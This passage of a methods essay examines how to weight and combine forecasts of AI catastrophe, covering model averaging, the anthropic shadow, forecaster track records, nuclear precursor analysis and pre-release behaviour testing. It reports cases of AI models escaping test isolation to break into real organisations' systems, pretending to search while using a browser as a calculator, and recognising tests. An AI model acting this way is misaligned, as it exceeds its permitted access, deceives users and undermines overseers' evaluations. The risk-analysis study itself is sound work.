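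The simulation covers uncertainty about the six numbers but not about the structure of the chain, apart from a check that merged some of the steps. If humanity instead survived only when six safeguards all worked, and people gave those safeguards the same probabilities they gave the six steps, then 9.65 per cent would be the probability of survival and catastrophe would have a probability of about 90 per cent. Giving this invented model a weight of 0.1 would raise the averaged risk from 9.65 to 17.7 per cent. The essay leaves uncertainty about structure for later work, but it could easily matter more than all the uncertainty in the simulation.

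### Choosing a rule

The linear pool is the right rule for combining probabilities across rival hypotheses about the world, such as whether advanced AI will remain a controllable tool or become an agent that resists being switched off. When several people estimate a probability from the same evidence, the geometric mean of their odds is a good default, with the median as a substitute if some answers look careless. Sevilla also uses the geometric mean of odds by default, but recommends the arithmetic mean of probabilities for models whose assumptions are mutually exclusive.

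A set of AI forecasts usually contains both kinds of disagreement, so an analyst may need both rules. Suppose three people who expect a controllable tool put the risk at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 per cent, and three who expect a resisting agent put it at 10, 20 and 40 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to a probability of 0.2 per cent for the first group and 20.9 per cent for the second. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the linear pool of these two probabilities is 10.6 per cent. A single geometric mean of the odds from all six forecasts gives 2.3 per cent, which is what the linear pool would give if the controllable-tool hypothesis had a weight of 0.9, although nobody has offered evidence for that weight.

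## Weighting forecasts of an event that has not happened

Bayesian model averaging gives more weight to hypotheses that predict the data well, but there are no data on AI catastrophes because none has happened. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. Estimates for asteroids and volcanoes could draw on historical frequencies, but every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion. Analysts who want evidence for their weights have to use the years without a catastrophe, forecasters' records on shorter-term questions, or smaller accidents.

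### Four safe years

Suppose AI catastrophe has a probability of 0.1 per cent a year under one model and 5 per cent under another. The chance of four safe years, roughly the time since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, is 0.999⁴ = 0.996 under the first model and 0.95⁴ = 0.815 under the second. If the models started with equal weight, four safe years reduce the second model's weight from 0.50 to 0.45, and the averaged probability of catastrophe in the fifth year falls from 2.55 to 2.3 per cent. The Bayes factor in favour of the first model is about 1.22, which is hardly worth mentioning on Kass and Raftery's scale. It would take about 60 safe years to reach 20, where the scale begins to count the evidence as strong.

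Survival does even less to distinguish between the published forecasts. In the 2023 study, the concerned experts gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. If the world reaches 2100 safely, the odds favouring the concerned group over the sceptics will be multiplied by 0.80, however the concerned group spread the risk over the century. Survival is stronger evidence against forecasts of imminent disaster. If a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 and none has occurred by then, the odds favouring that forecaster over a sceptic will fall by about half.

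A third kind of model ties the danger to a level of AI capability instead of a date. In the table, such a model gives no chance of catastrophe until AI systems match the best humans at every task, and a 20 per cent chance each year after that. The calculation assumes that AI did not reach this level during the four years.

| Model | Chance of four safe years | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
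| 0.1% a year | 0.996 | 0.333 | 0.354 |
| 5% a year | 0.815 | 0.333 | 0.290 |
| No danger yet, 20% a year later | 1 | 0.333 | 0.356 |

The model that predicts the highest future risk now has slightly more weight than any other. The same thing happens when damage accumulates. The steel bridge joint had a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of failing in its first ten years, so ten years without failure are almost no evidence against the prediction that it will fail after 25 years.

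Many experts tie the danger to capability. In its 2026 panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives this a 1 per cent chance by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. If progress is slow, the chance is 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 1 per cent by 2050. Even with rapid progress, these experts place nine tenths of the century's risk after 2030, so they would learn very little from reaching that year safely.

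Evidence can count against a model of this kind unless its threshold is vague. Once AI has clearly passed the threshold, each safe year multiplies the model's odds relative to a no-danger model by 0.8, and ten safe years multiply them by 0.11. A forecaster who then raises the threshold has proposed a new model, which needs its own prior weight.

### The anthropic shadow

Some writers would reject even the factor of 0.82. Nobody can observe the extinction of their own species, so anyone who examines the record will find that their species survived, whatever the hazard was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) therefore argues that people who rely on observed frequencies systematically underestimate the catastrophes that would have left no observers. The title refers to the histories that nobody could have lived to see. Tegmark and Bostrom had already used this idea to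 object to the collider study. They wrote that if observers take at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long does not rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every thousand years.

The 2010 paper uses supervolcanoes as an example. Suppose there is a probability P of an eruption before each generation, and life survives an eruption with a probability of 0.1. If P is one half, the chance that a generation was preceded by an eruption, given that life survived, is

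(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

Survivors should therefore expect to find traces of an eruption in about one generation in eleven, although the true probability is one in two. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times the estimate from the record.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that the conclusion ignores the evidence of life's survival, which would have been unlikely if eruptions were that common. Comparing P = 1/2 with P = 1/11 for a record of eleven generations with one eruption shows how the two effects combine.

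| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven generations | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 281 in favour of 1/11 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given survival | 0.39 | 0.099 | 3.9 in favour of 1/2 |
| Both | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 72 in favour of 1/11 |

The second row contains the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues, which does favour the higher rate, but survival itself favours the lower rate much more strongly. The combined factor of 72 is the same as a geologist would calculate for a harmless volcano, because the 0.1 chance of surviving the single eruption multiplies both probabilities and cancels.

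Thomas disputes a fishing analogy that makes the shadow seem plausible. In the analogy, a woman whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas argues that this depends on why she has that net. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the existence of an eleventh generation is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, even though its members could not have found one in their past.

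Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history but whose existence never depended on it. She would count the Earth's survival as evidence in the ordinary way. A human who knows the same facts about volcanoes differs from her only in knowing "I am the human", and it is hard to see how that could change an estimate of how often volcanoes erupt. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that the simple estimate from frequencies is probably fine, although its author worries about having missed something, since many clever people accept the anthropic shadow.

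A more disputable step in Thomas's argument is that we should match our beliefs to the known chances in ordinary situations, and not make our reasoning about a coin depend on how many people will be born as a result of the toss. Some philosophers argue instead that an early end to humanity is more probable than the physical chances suggest. Suppose you don't know who you are, and the world contains either 10 people or 100. Learning your name then favours the smaller world by a factor of about 10, because you had a better chance of being that particular person in it. The philosophers apply similar reasoning to humanity's future. Thomas's position seems sensible, but it is a choice between theories of probability, and volcanic records can't settle that choice.

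The dispute matters most for long records. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, which supports a yearly extinction rate from natural hazards of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a rate of 7 in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who calculated these figures, worried that the comparison could mislead if humans needed most of that time to become capable of studying their past. In the extreme case, their corrected method gives both rates the same support. Thomas answers that the correction assumes humans survived long enough to become observers, when that survival is itself strong evidence of a low rate.

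For AI, however, the relevant record is only about four years long, so the dispute is over whether to multiply the pessimist's odds by 0.82 or by 1. The shadow could also apply only to outcomes that leave nobody to revise a forecast, and many of the forecast catastrophes would leave observers. The tournament's definition of extinction allows for almost 5,000 survivors, the panel's catastrophe could leave nearly 90 per cent of humanity alive, and people who had permanently lost power to AI systems might well know it.

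### Accuracy on nearer questions

One could give more weight to forecasters who have been right about AI so far. The 2022 tournament makes it possible to check forecasters' accuracy, because its 169 participants also answered short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Four of the resolved questions concerned well-known tests of AI: competition problems in mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

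| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| All four, if independent | 0.20% | 0.0031% | 65 |

If we treat each group as a model and multiply its four probabilities, the Bayes factor is about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. If both groups started with equal weights, the experts would now have a weight of 0.985. In the same tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The new weights would raise the average of these two forecasts from 1.7 to 3.0 per cent, which is almost the same as the experts' forecast.

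The first step of this calculation is wrong because it treats the four questions as independent. They all depend heavily on how fast language models improved, and two of them are about mathematics. A superforecaster who expected slow progress made one mistake, but the calculation counts it four times. In the extreme case where the results are as strongly correlated as possible, each group's probability that all four occur equals its probability for the least expected one. The Bayes factor is then 8.6/2.3, or 3.7, and the experts' weight is 0.79. We don't know the right factor because nobody asked either group for a joint probability.

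The four questions are also a selection from 38. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts did worse on two climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

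In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. A general tendency to expect rapid change would have produced a good record on AI and a poor one on climate technology, without special insight into either. Climate experts are different people from AI experts, and it is fair to argue for keeping the factor of 65 because a forecast about AI should be judged on questions about AI. But with so few questions, we can't tell whether the AI experts' record came from knowledge of AI or from a tendency to expect rapid change.

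When every question was scored equally, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. An analyst who set weights from this record alone would have to give that rule a substantial share, even though it would never predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

In this tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence against using short-range weights for long-range forecasts. If accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, giving accurate people more weight will leave the average risk estimate roughly unchanged. The increase from 1.7 to 3.0 per cent came from treating each of two groups as one person and looking only at four questions on which their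 answers differed in the same direction.

Karger and colleagues found a pattern that may help explain this. Participants who were strongly concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but their near-term forecasts resembled everyone else's. Their scores on short-range questions therefore could not be used to judge whether their long-range forecasts were better or worse. The same problem arose with the steel anchors, where two models agreed at every tested load but disagreed at 12 kilonewtons.

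Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, whose answers are known or easy to find out. In several studies, this method beat simple averaging. Beard and colleagues suggest that success in predicting short-term AI milestones might be a guide to long-term judgement, but they see no obvious way to find out how the two are related. They add that even superforecasters did noticeably worse on questions more than twelve months ahead.

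The results on AI are a modest reason to prefer the experts' forecasts, but only their forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. In Carlsmith's chain, capability enters mainly through the first premise, that it will be possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would gain them. Raising the probability of that premise from 65 to 100 per cent moves the probability of catastrophe from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent. The remaining premises concern incentives, control and the spread of damage, and a correct forecast of an Olympiad medal is little evidence of skill at forecasting those.

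More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. In one, the experts gave a 9 per cent probability, and the superforecasters 1 per cent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the odds will shift by a factor of 9 towards the experts, and if he does not, they will shift by a factor of about 1.1 towards the superforecasters. Either result will again be evidence mainly of how well each group forecasts capability.

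### How nuclear regulators use near misses

Engineers faced a similar shortage of data with nuclear reactors, where severe accidents are rare but smaller faults are common. In the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to study these faults. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme published its first major report in 1982, and its main aim is to assess the combined risk from all the country's operating plants.

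A precursor is an event that could have led to an accident if other things had also gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two quantities that analysts calculate for precursors. The first, the conditional core damage probability, is the chance that the event would have damaged the reactor core. The second, used for a fault that leaves a safeguard unavailable for a time, is how much the fault increased the probability of core damage.

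Suppose a certain kind of pipe leak leads to core damage only if two pumps then fail, one with probability 1 in 100 and the other, independently, with probability 1 in 50. The conditional probability of core damage given a leak is 1 in 5,000. If plants across the country have 20 such leaks in a decade, the expected number of core-damage accidents from leaks is 20/5,000, or 0.004 per decade, although none has ever happened. This estimate would count against a model that predicted one such accident per decade. The leaks are informative because engineers know which safeguards must fail before a leak damages the core, and how often each one fails.

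Most reported events turn out to be minor. Operators of U.S. nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the first screening removed 141, leaving 24 for analysis as potential precursors (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). One precursor from that year was a relief valve at the South Texas Project that failed to open from the control room. The failure increased the probability of core damage by an estimated 3 in a million (Hunter, 2025, *Final ASP Analysis*).

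Near misses can play the same role outside engineering. Beard and colleagues, drawing on work by Gordon Woo, consider asteroids of a size that strikes the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. The chance of no strike in a century is about two in three, and an analyst who counted only strikes would then probably put the risk too low. The analyst could also count asteroids that pass nearby. If 40 of them came within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre during the century, the expected number of strikes, ignoring gravity, would follow from geometry. It would be 0.4, because a circle of that radius has a hundred times the cross-sectional area of the Earth.

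### AI incidents as precursors

In July 2026 AI companies disclosed several events that look like precursors. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models undergoing security tests got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI calls this a "warning shot". In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that AI agents also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

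An analyst in the NRC's position would next ask what safeguards remained and how likely they were to fail. For an AI agent outside its test environment, these might include the company's monitoring, the security of the systems the agent reaches, the model's own training, and people's ability to shut it down. The incidents provide a little evidence about some of these. Anthropic did not notice its incidents until it went looking, and the two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed them either. The newest of the three Claude models stopped once there was evidence that its target was real, whereas the oldest carried on. But three incidents are far too few to estimate a failure rate for any safeguard, and no one has a list of the safeguards whose failure would lead to a catastrophe, as the reactor analyst has for core damage.

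The companies also describe the causes differently. OpenAI says that its models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because a misconfiguration left internet access open to models that had been told they had none. A forecaster who sees AI as a controllable tool will favour Anthropic's account, and one who expects AI agents to resist control will cite OpenAI's. The incidents give a Bayes factor between these views only if both sides had stated beforehand how probable such events were, because hindsight would bias any probabilities they gave now.

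### From a harm event to a catastrophe

The 2026 panel did record forecasts of a less severe harm event, defined as one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 per cent. Both groups put a quarter of that probability before about the end of 2031, or roughly 16 and 18 per cent. If such an event happens by then, it will shift the odds between the two groups by a factor of only 1.1.

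The two groups nearly agree on this event, but in 2022 the tournament's experts and superforecasters, who were not all the same people, differed eightfold on extinction. Much of the disagreement may therefore concern what follows a harm event. Suppose two forecasters both give the harm event a 62 per cent probability and believe catastrophe can happen only after one. The first thinks one harm event in 10 leads to catastrophe, and the second thinks one in 10,000 does. Their forecasts of catastrophe are 6.2 and 0.0062 per cent. If the harm event occurs, the forecasts rise to 10 and 0.01 per cent, and the forecasters still disagree by a factor of 1,000. To choose between them, we need a model that links the harm event to catastrophe, and evidence about that link.

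One candidate is a statistical law for the sizes of disasters. Beard and colleagues describe studies that assume a power law for deaths from biological attacks and use small attacks to estimate the chance of enormous ones. A similar law for AI would have to extrapolate from 50 deaths to about 800 million, a tenth of humanity. If the chance of exceeding a given number of deaths falls with the square root of that number, one in 4,000 events that kill at least 50 people will kill at least 800 million. If it falls in direct proportion to the number, one in 16 million will. There are too few AI disasters to estimate the exponent, which determines how fast the chance falls. Using such a law also means assuming that large disasters are scaled-up versions of small ones. The panel most often expected harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and a takeover by power-seeking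 AI systems might have little in common with a failed power grid.

Analysts can instead break the path to an event into steps, as the National Academies did for the O-rings, but people who agree on the steps may still assign them different probabilities. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that research on influenza viruses will start a pandemic. Both are products of the chance of a laboratory infection and the chance that it escapes control, yet they differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

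Bayesian networks are a more flexible version of the same idea. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes, and observing a near miss anywhere in the network changes the probabilities elsewhere. Beard and colleagues rate these networks among the best available methods, though they found no one who had applied them directly to existential risk by 2020. They also warn that the modeller's priors matter a great deal when evidence is sparse. For AI, most entries in the tables would have to come from judgement, and such judgements can differ widely. McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters and worried experts, for example, drew very different conclusions from the same warning sign.

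A harm event should not necessarily raise the forecast. Some members of the 2026 panel expected warning events to bring in protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Suppose the risk is 4 per cent before a harm event, and will be 8 per cent afterwards if governments ignore it and 1 per cent if they respond well. The event then lowers the overall risk if the chance of a good response is above 57 per cent. The NRC's analysts avoid this complication because they ask what would have happened with the safeguards the plant had on the day, whereas a forecast for 2100 has to include the safeguards that people will build after the event.

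## Weighting models of a system that keeps changing

The weights in Bayesian model averaging (BMA) come from past cases, so they help with a new case only if it resembles the old ones. Statisticians make this idea precise with exchangeability. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) defines observations as exchangeable if rearranging them leaves their joint probability unchanged.

### What the weights assume about order

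For the steel anchors, model B started by treating every failure rate as equally likely. If exactly one of three tests is a failure, the probability of that sequence is 1/12 whether the failure comes first, second or last, so the tests are exchangeable under this model. They are not independent, because each failure makes the next more likely. The first anchor has a 1/2 chance of failing, and the second has a 2/3 chance if the first fails.

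De Finetti's theorem connects exchangeability with the marginal likelihood. If an unlimited series of pass-or-fail results is exchangeable, it behaves as if every anchor had the same unknown failure rate, with a prior over that rate. The marginal likelihood averages over this rate, so an analyst who calculates it this way assumes that the order of the tests carries no information. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) calls this the natural assumption for random sampling. Damage models account for the order of events within one board or crack, but they still treat different boards or plates as exchangeable.

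Suppose the factory tests 50 anchors and five fail. Model A, which fixes the failure rate at 0.1, gets a weight of 0.90, and BMA puts the next anchor's failure probability at about 0.10. BMA gives the same answer if all five failures came in the last ten tests, even though half of those ten anchors failed. If the tests were exchangeable, all five failures would fall in the last ten only about once in 8,400 times. An engineer seeing this would suspect a bad batch of steel and stop relying on the 0.10.

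### Heavier traffic on the same steel

Next year is never strictly exchangeable with last year. *Six Statistical Senses* suggests that people who call them exchangeable usually mean only that, once they have allowed for everything they can describe about the future, the remaining uncertainty resembles the uncertainty in the past.

Engineers can often meet this weaker condition, because a structure's surroundings change while the physics of damage stays the same. The steel bridge joint uses up 4 per cent of its life each year, so after ten years Miner's sum is 0.4. If lorries then get heavier and every stress range rises by 10 per cent, the yearly damage rises by a third, to 5.3 per cent, because life is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress range. The joint then has about 11 years left instead of 15. The laboratory tests remain as relevant as before, because a stress cycle of a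 given size causes the same damage in any year.

A warmer climate changes the chance of snow in the timber simulations but not the damage equations. After a repair, the engineer starts a new damage sum for the new weld. Keeping the same equation fails only when the change acts through something missing from it. If road salt starts to corrode the joint, for example, cycles of the same size do more damage, and the engineer needs new tests.

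### Dynamic model averaging

Sometimes the best model changes, and nobody can predict when or how. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010), in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, dealt with this problem in a cold rolling mill, which presses metal strip to a set thickness. They wanted to predict the strip's thickness as it left the rollers, but the gauge measured it only about a metre further on.

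Dynamic model averaging (DMA) adds one step to BMA. Before each update, it raises the old weights to a power α, slightly below 1, and rescales them to add up to 1:

new wₖ = wₖ^α / Σⱼ wⱼ^α

It then multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the new measurement, as BMA does. With α = 1, the method is ordinary BMA.

The table applies a power of 0.9 to the weights of the Canadian and gamma-process timber models, with no new data. The last column uses the two models' failure probabilities from the earlier illustration, 1.35 and 6.2 in 1,000.

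| Steps without data | Canadian | Gamma process | Averaged failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 2.0 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 2.5 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3.0 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 3.5 in 1,000 |

In BMA, the logarithm of the Bayes factor is a sum with one term for each observation. DMA multiplies the term for an observation i steps old by αⁱ, so old evidence fades gradually. This leaves the equivalent of about 1/(1 − α) observations, which is 10 for α = 0.9 and 100 for the 0.99 that Raftery and colleagues chose. The mill took a sample every 4 centimetres, so 100 samples cover 4 metres of strip, or four seconds at one metre per second.

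Raftery and colleagues used data from 19,058 samples of a single strip. While the process was settling down, the averaged prediction of 17 models missed the true thickness by more than the 10-micron tolerance in 42 of 175 samples, compared with 46 for the best of the three models that engineers had used before. Over the rest of the strip, the figures were 519 and 523 out of 18,858. The gain is small, but averaging achieved it without anyone having to know in advance which model was best. They also made artificial data in which the true equation changed at sample 12,000. The correct model had the highest weight for 69 per cent of the samples before the change and 65 per cent after it.

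### The cost of forgetting

In the timber example, forgetting raised the averaged failure probability by more than half in ten steps, although the timber had not changed. Without data, DMA moves all weights towards equality, regardless of why the analyst made them unequal. A weight of 0.1 per cent would rise to 8 per cent after ten such steps. If that weight belonged to the pessimistic model in an average of very small failure probabilities, the average could rise by a factor of about 80.

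Forgetting also limits how much analysts can learn from weak evidence. In ordinary BMA, about 60 years without an AI catastrophe favour a model with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk over one with a 5 per cent risk by 20 to 1. If analysts start with equal weights and raise them to the power 0.9 each year, the odds never exceed 1.65 to 1, even after a thousand safe years, because the discount on past evidence eventually cancels what each new year adds.

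Forgetting old evidence therefore helps only if useful new evidence arrives faster than the system changes. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) reports tests of DMA with different powers. Very strong forgetting predicted well on two datasets that changed a lot, but rival methods did better on three others. DMA also cannot add models, so it can follow a change only if an existing model describes the changed system.

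### Many runs of one AI model

A company can observe one version of an AI model answering millions of requests, which is far more evidence than an engineer gets about one bridge. But dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in tests of a few hundred requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from such tests to use on a much larger scale. Instead of recording only whether an answer was harmful, they measure each request's elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their method has three steps:

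1. Convert each request's p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as the top 1 in 90,000, to forecast the riskiest request among 90,000.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces the behaviour once in 10⁶ answers, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight-line extrapolation implies that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, to 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 answers.

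Jones and colleagues tried this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test size, deployment size and AI model, 72 per cent were. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

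A factor of ten is a large error by most standards, but it is small compared with the disagreements about AI catastrophe, and researchers could check these forecasts. The method assumes that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

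Developers can also search for requests that make an AI model misbehave. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), such searches find extreme failures but do not give their probability in use. An analyst needs that probability to weight rival models.

### The next version

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast, before release, how a new version of a model would behave. They took real conversations with OpenAI's previous model, removed the last answer and had the new model write its own. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

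The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

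They also compared their forecasts with a simple rule that treats the two versions as exchangeable and predicts that the new one will misbehave exactly as often as the last. The simulation was more accurate than the rule for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that had become at least 1.5 times more or less common since the previous version. Treating the versions as exchangeable therefore worked well for nearly half of the behaviours, but nobody could have been sure beforehand which ones.

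Even a single version may not behave consistently. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one version was in use than it did between one version and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions after release.

AI models can also recognise many tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem, since GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests.

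However, OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. People may also use a more capable model for purposes that the old conversations do not include.

### How fast the models change

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If time horizons doubled every four months, for example, they would grow eightfold in a year.

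The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, only slightly more than one doubling.

The rate may also be changing. METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on one set of benchmarks (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The cause is uncertain.

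Forecasts of AI capability can go out of date before the survey collecting them closes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, in which respondents forecast how long a task AI models would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

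DMA could suit rival forecasts of time horizons or misbehaviour rates, because every release brings new measurements. It would not suit rival forecasts of catastrophe, because there are no such measurements and the weights would drift towards equality while the AI models changed several times over.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that a bridge will collapse may lead engineers to strengthen it, and a forecast about AI may likewise lead people to prevent what it predicts. Jones and colleagues want developers to use their forecasts to fix rare failures before they happen, and OpenAI says its simulations have already influenced decisions about releases. Governments may respond too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel survey, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI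 system's initial release on safety grounds. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already in use.

Such responses can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose one forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance that a new AI model will cause a serious accident, and another gives 5 per cent. The company believes the first forecaster and corrects the fault, and no accident happens. A simple application of Bayes' rule would multiply the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, even though the warning may have been correct.

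Forecasters can avoid this by giving separate probabilities for a release with the fault and a release without it. But only one of the releases will happen, so the other forecast can't be scored. This is less of a problem for software than for bridges, because a company can keep the faulty version and run it on replayed conversations. That would show how often it misbehaves, but not whether the misbehaviour would have caused an accident.

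Most models of AI risk leave such responses out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who were concerned that these models describe one moment while attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Modelling this adaptation would add many parameters that nobody can estimate well. Modellers could instead update simple models often, but participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

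Jackson and colleagues also suggest using BMA to combine several models of AI risk, as researchers do in weather forecasting. Weather is an easier case, however, because every day brings a new outcome and the atmosphere does not respond to the forecast. The daily outcomes make it possible to estimate the weights from a sliding window of recent days, as in earlier work that Raftery and colleagues mention.

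### Forecasts that depend on capability

Engineers allow for heavier traffic by including the load in their equations, and forecasters can similarly make the risk of catastrophe depend on how capable AI becomes. The panel's median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. An analyst who considers only these two scenarios and gives them weights of 70 and 30 per cent gets

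0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%

An advantage of this is that new evidence about capability changes the scenario weights but need not change the two conditional forecasts. If a test result is three times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, observing it raises the weight of the rapid scenario from 0.30 to 0.56 and the averaged risk from 4.4 to 6.5 per cent. BMA can update the weights here because the scenarios predict different results and those results arrive every few months.

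However, the answer now depends heavily on the scenario weights, and the 70 and 30 per cent are only an example. With the weights reversed, the risk is 7.6 per cent. The two scenarios also leave out much of what could happen. AI that surpasses the best humans at office work but not at physical tasks fits neither, so an analyst would need at least one more scenario, with its own weight and risk.

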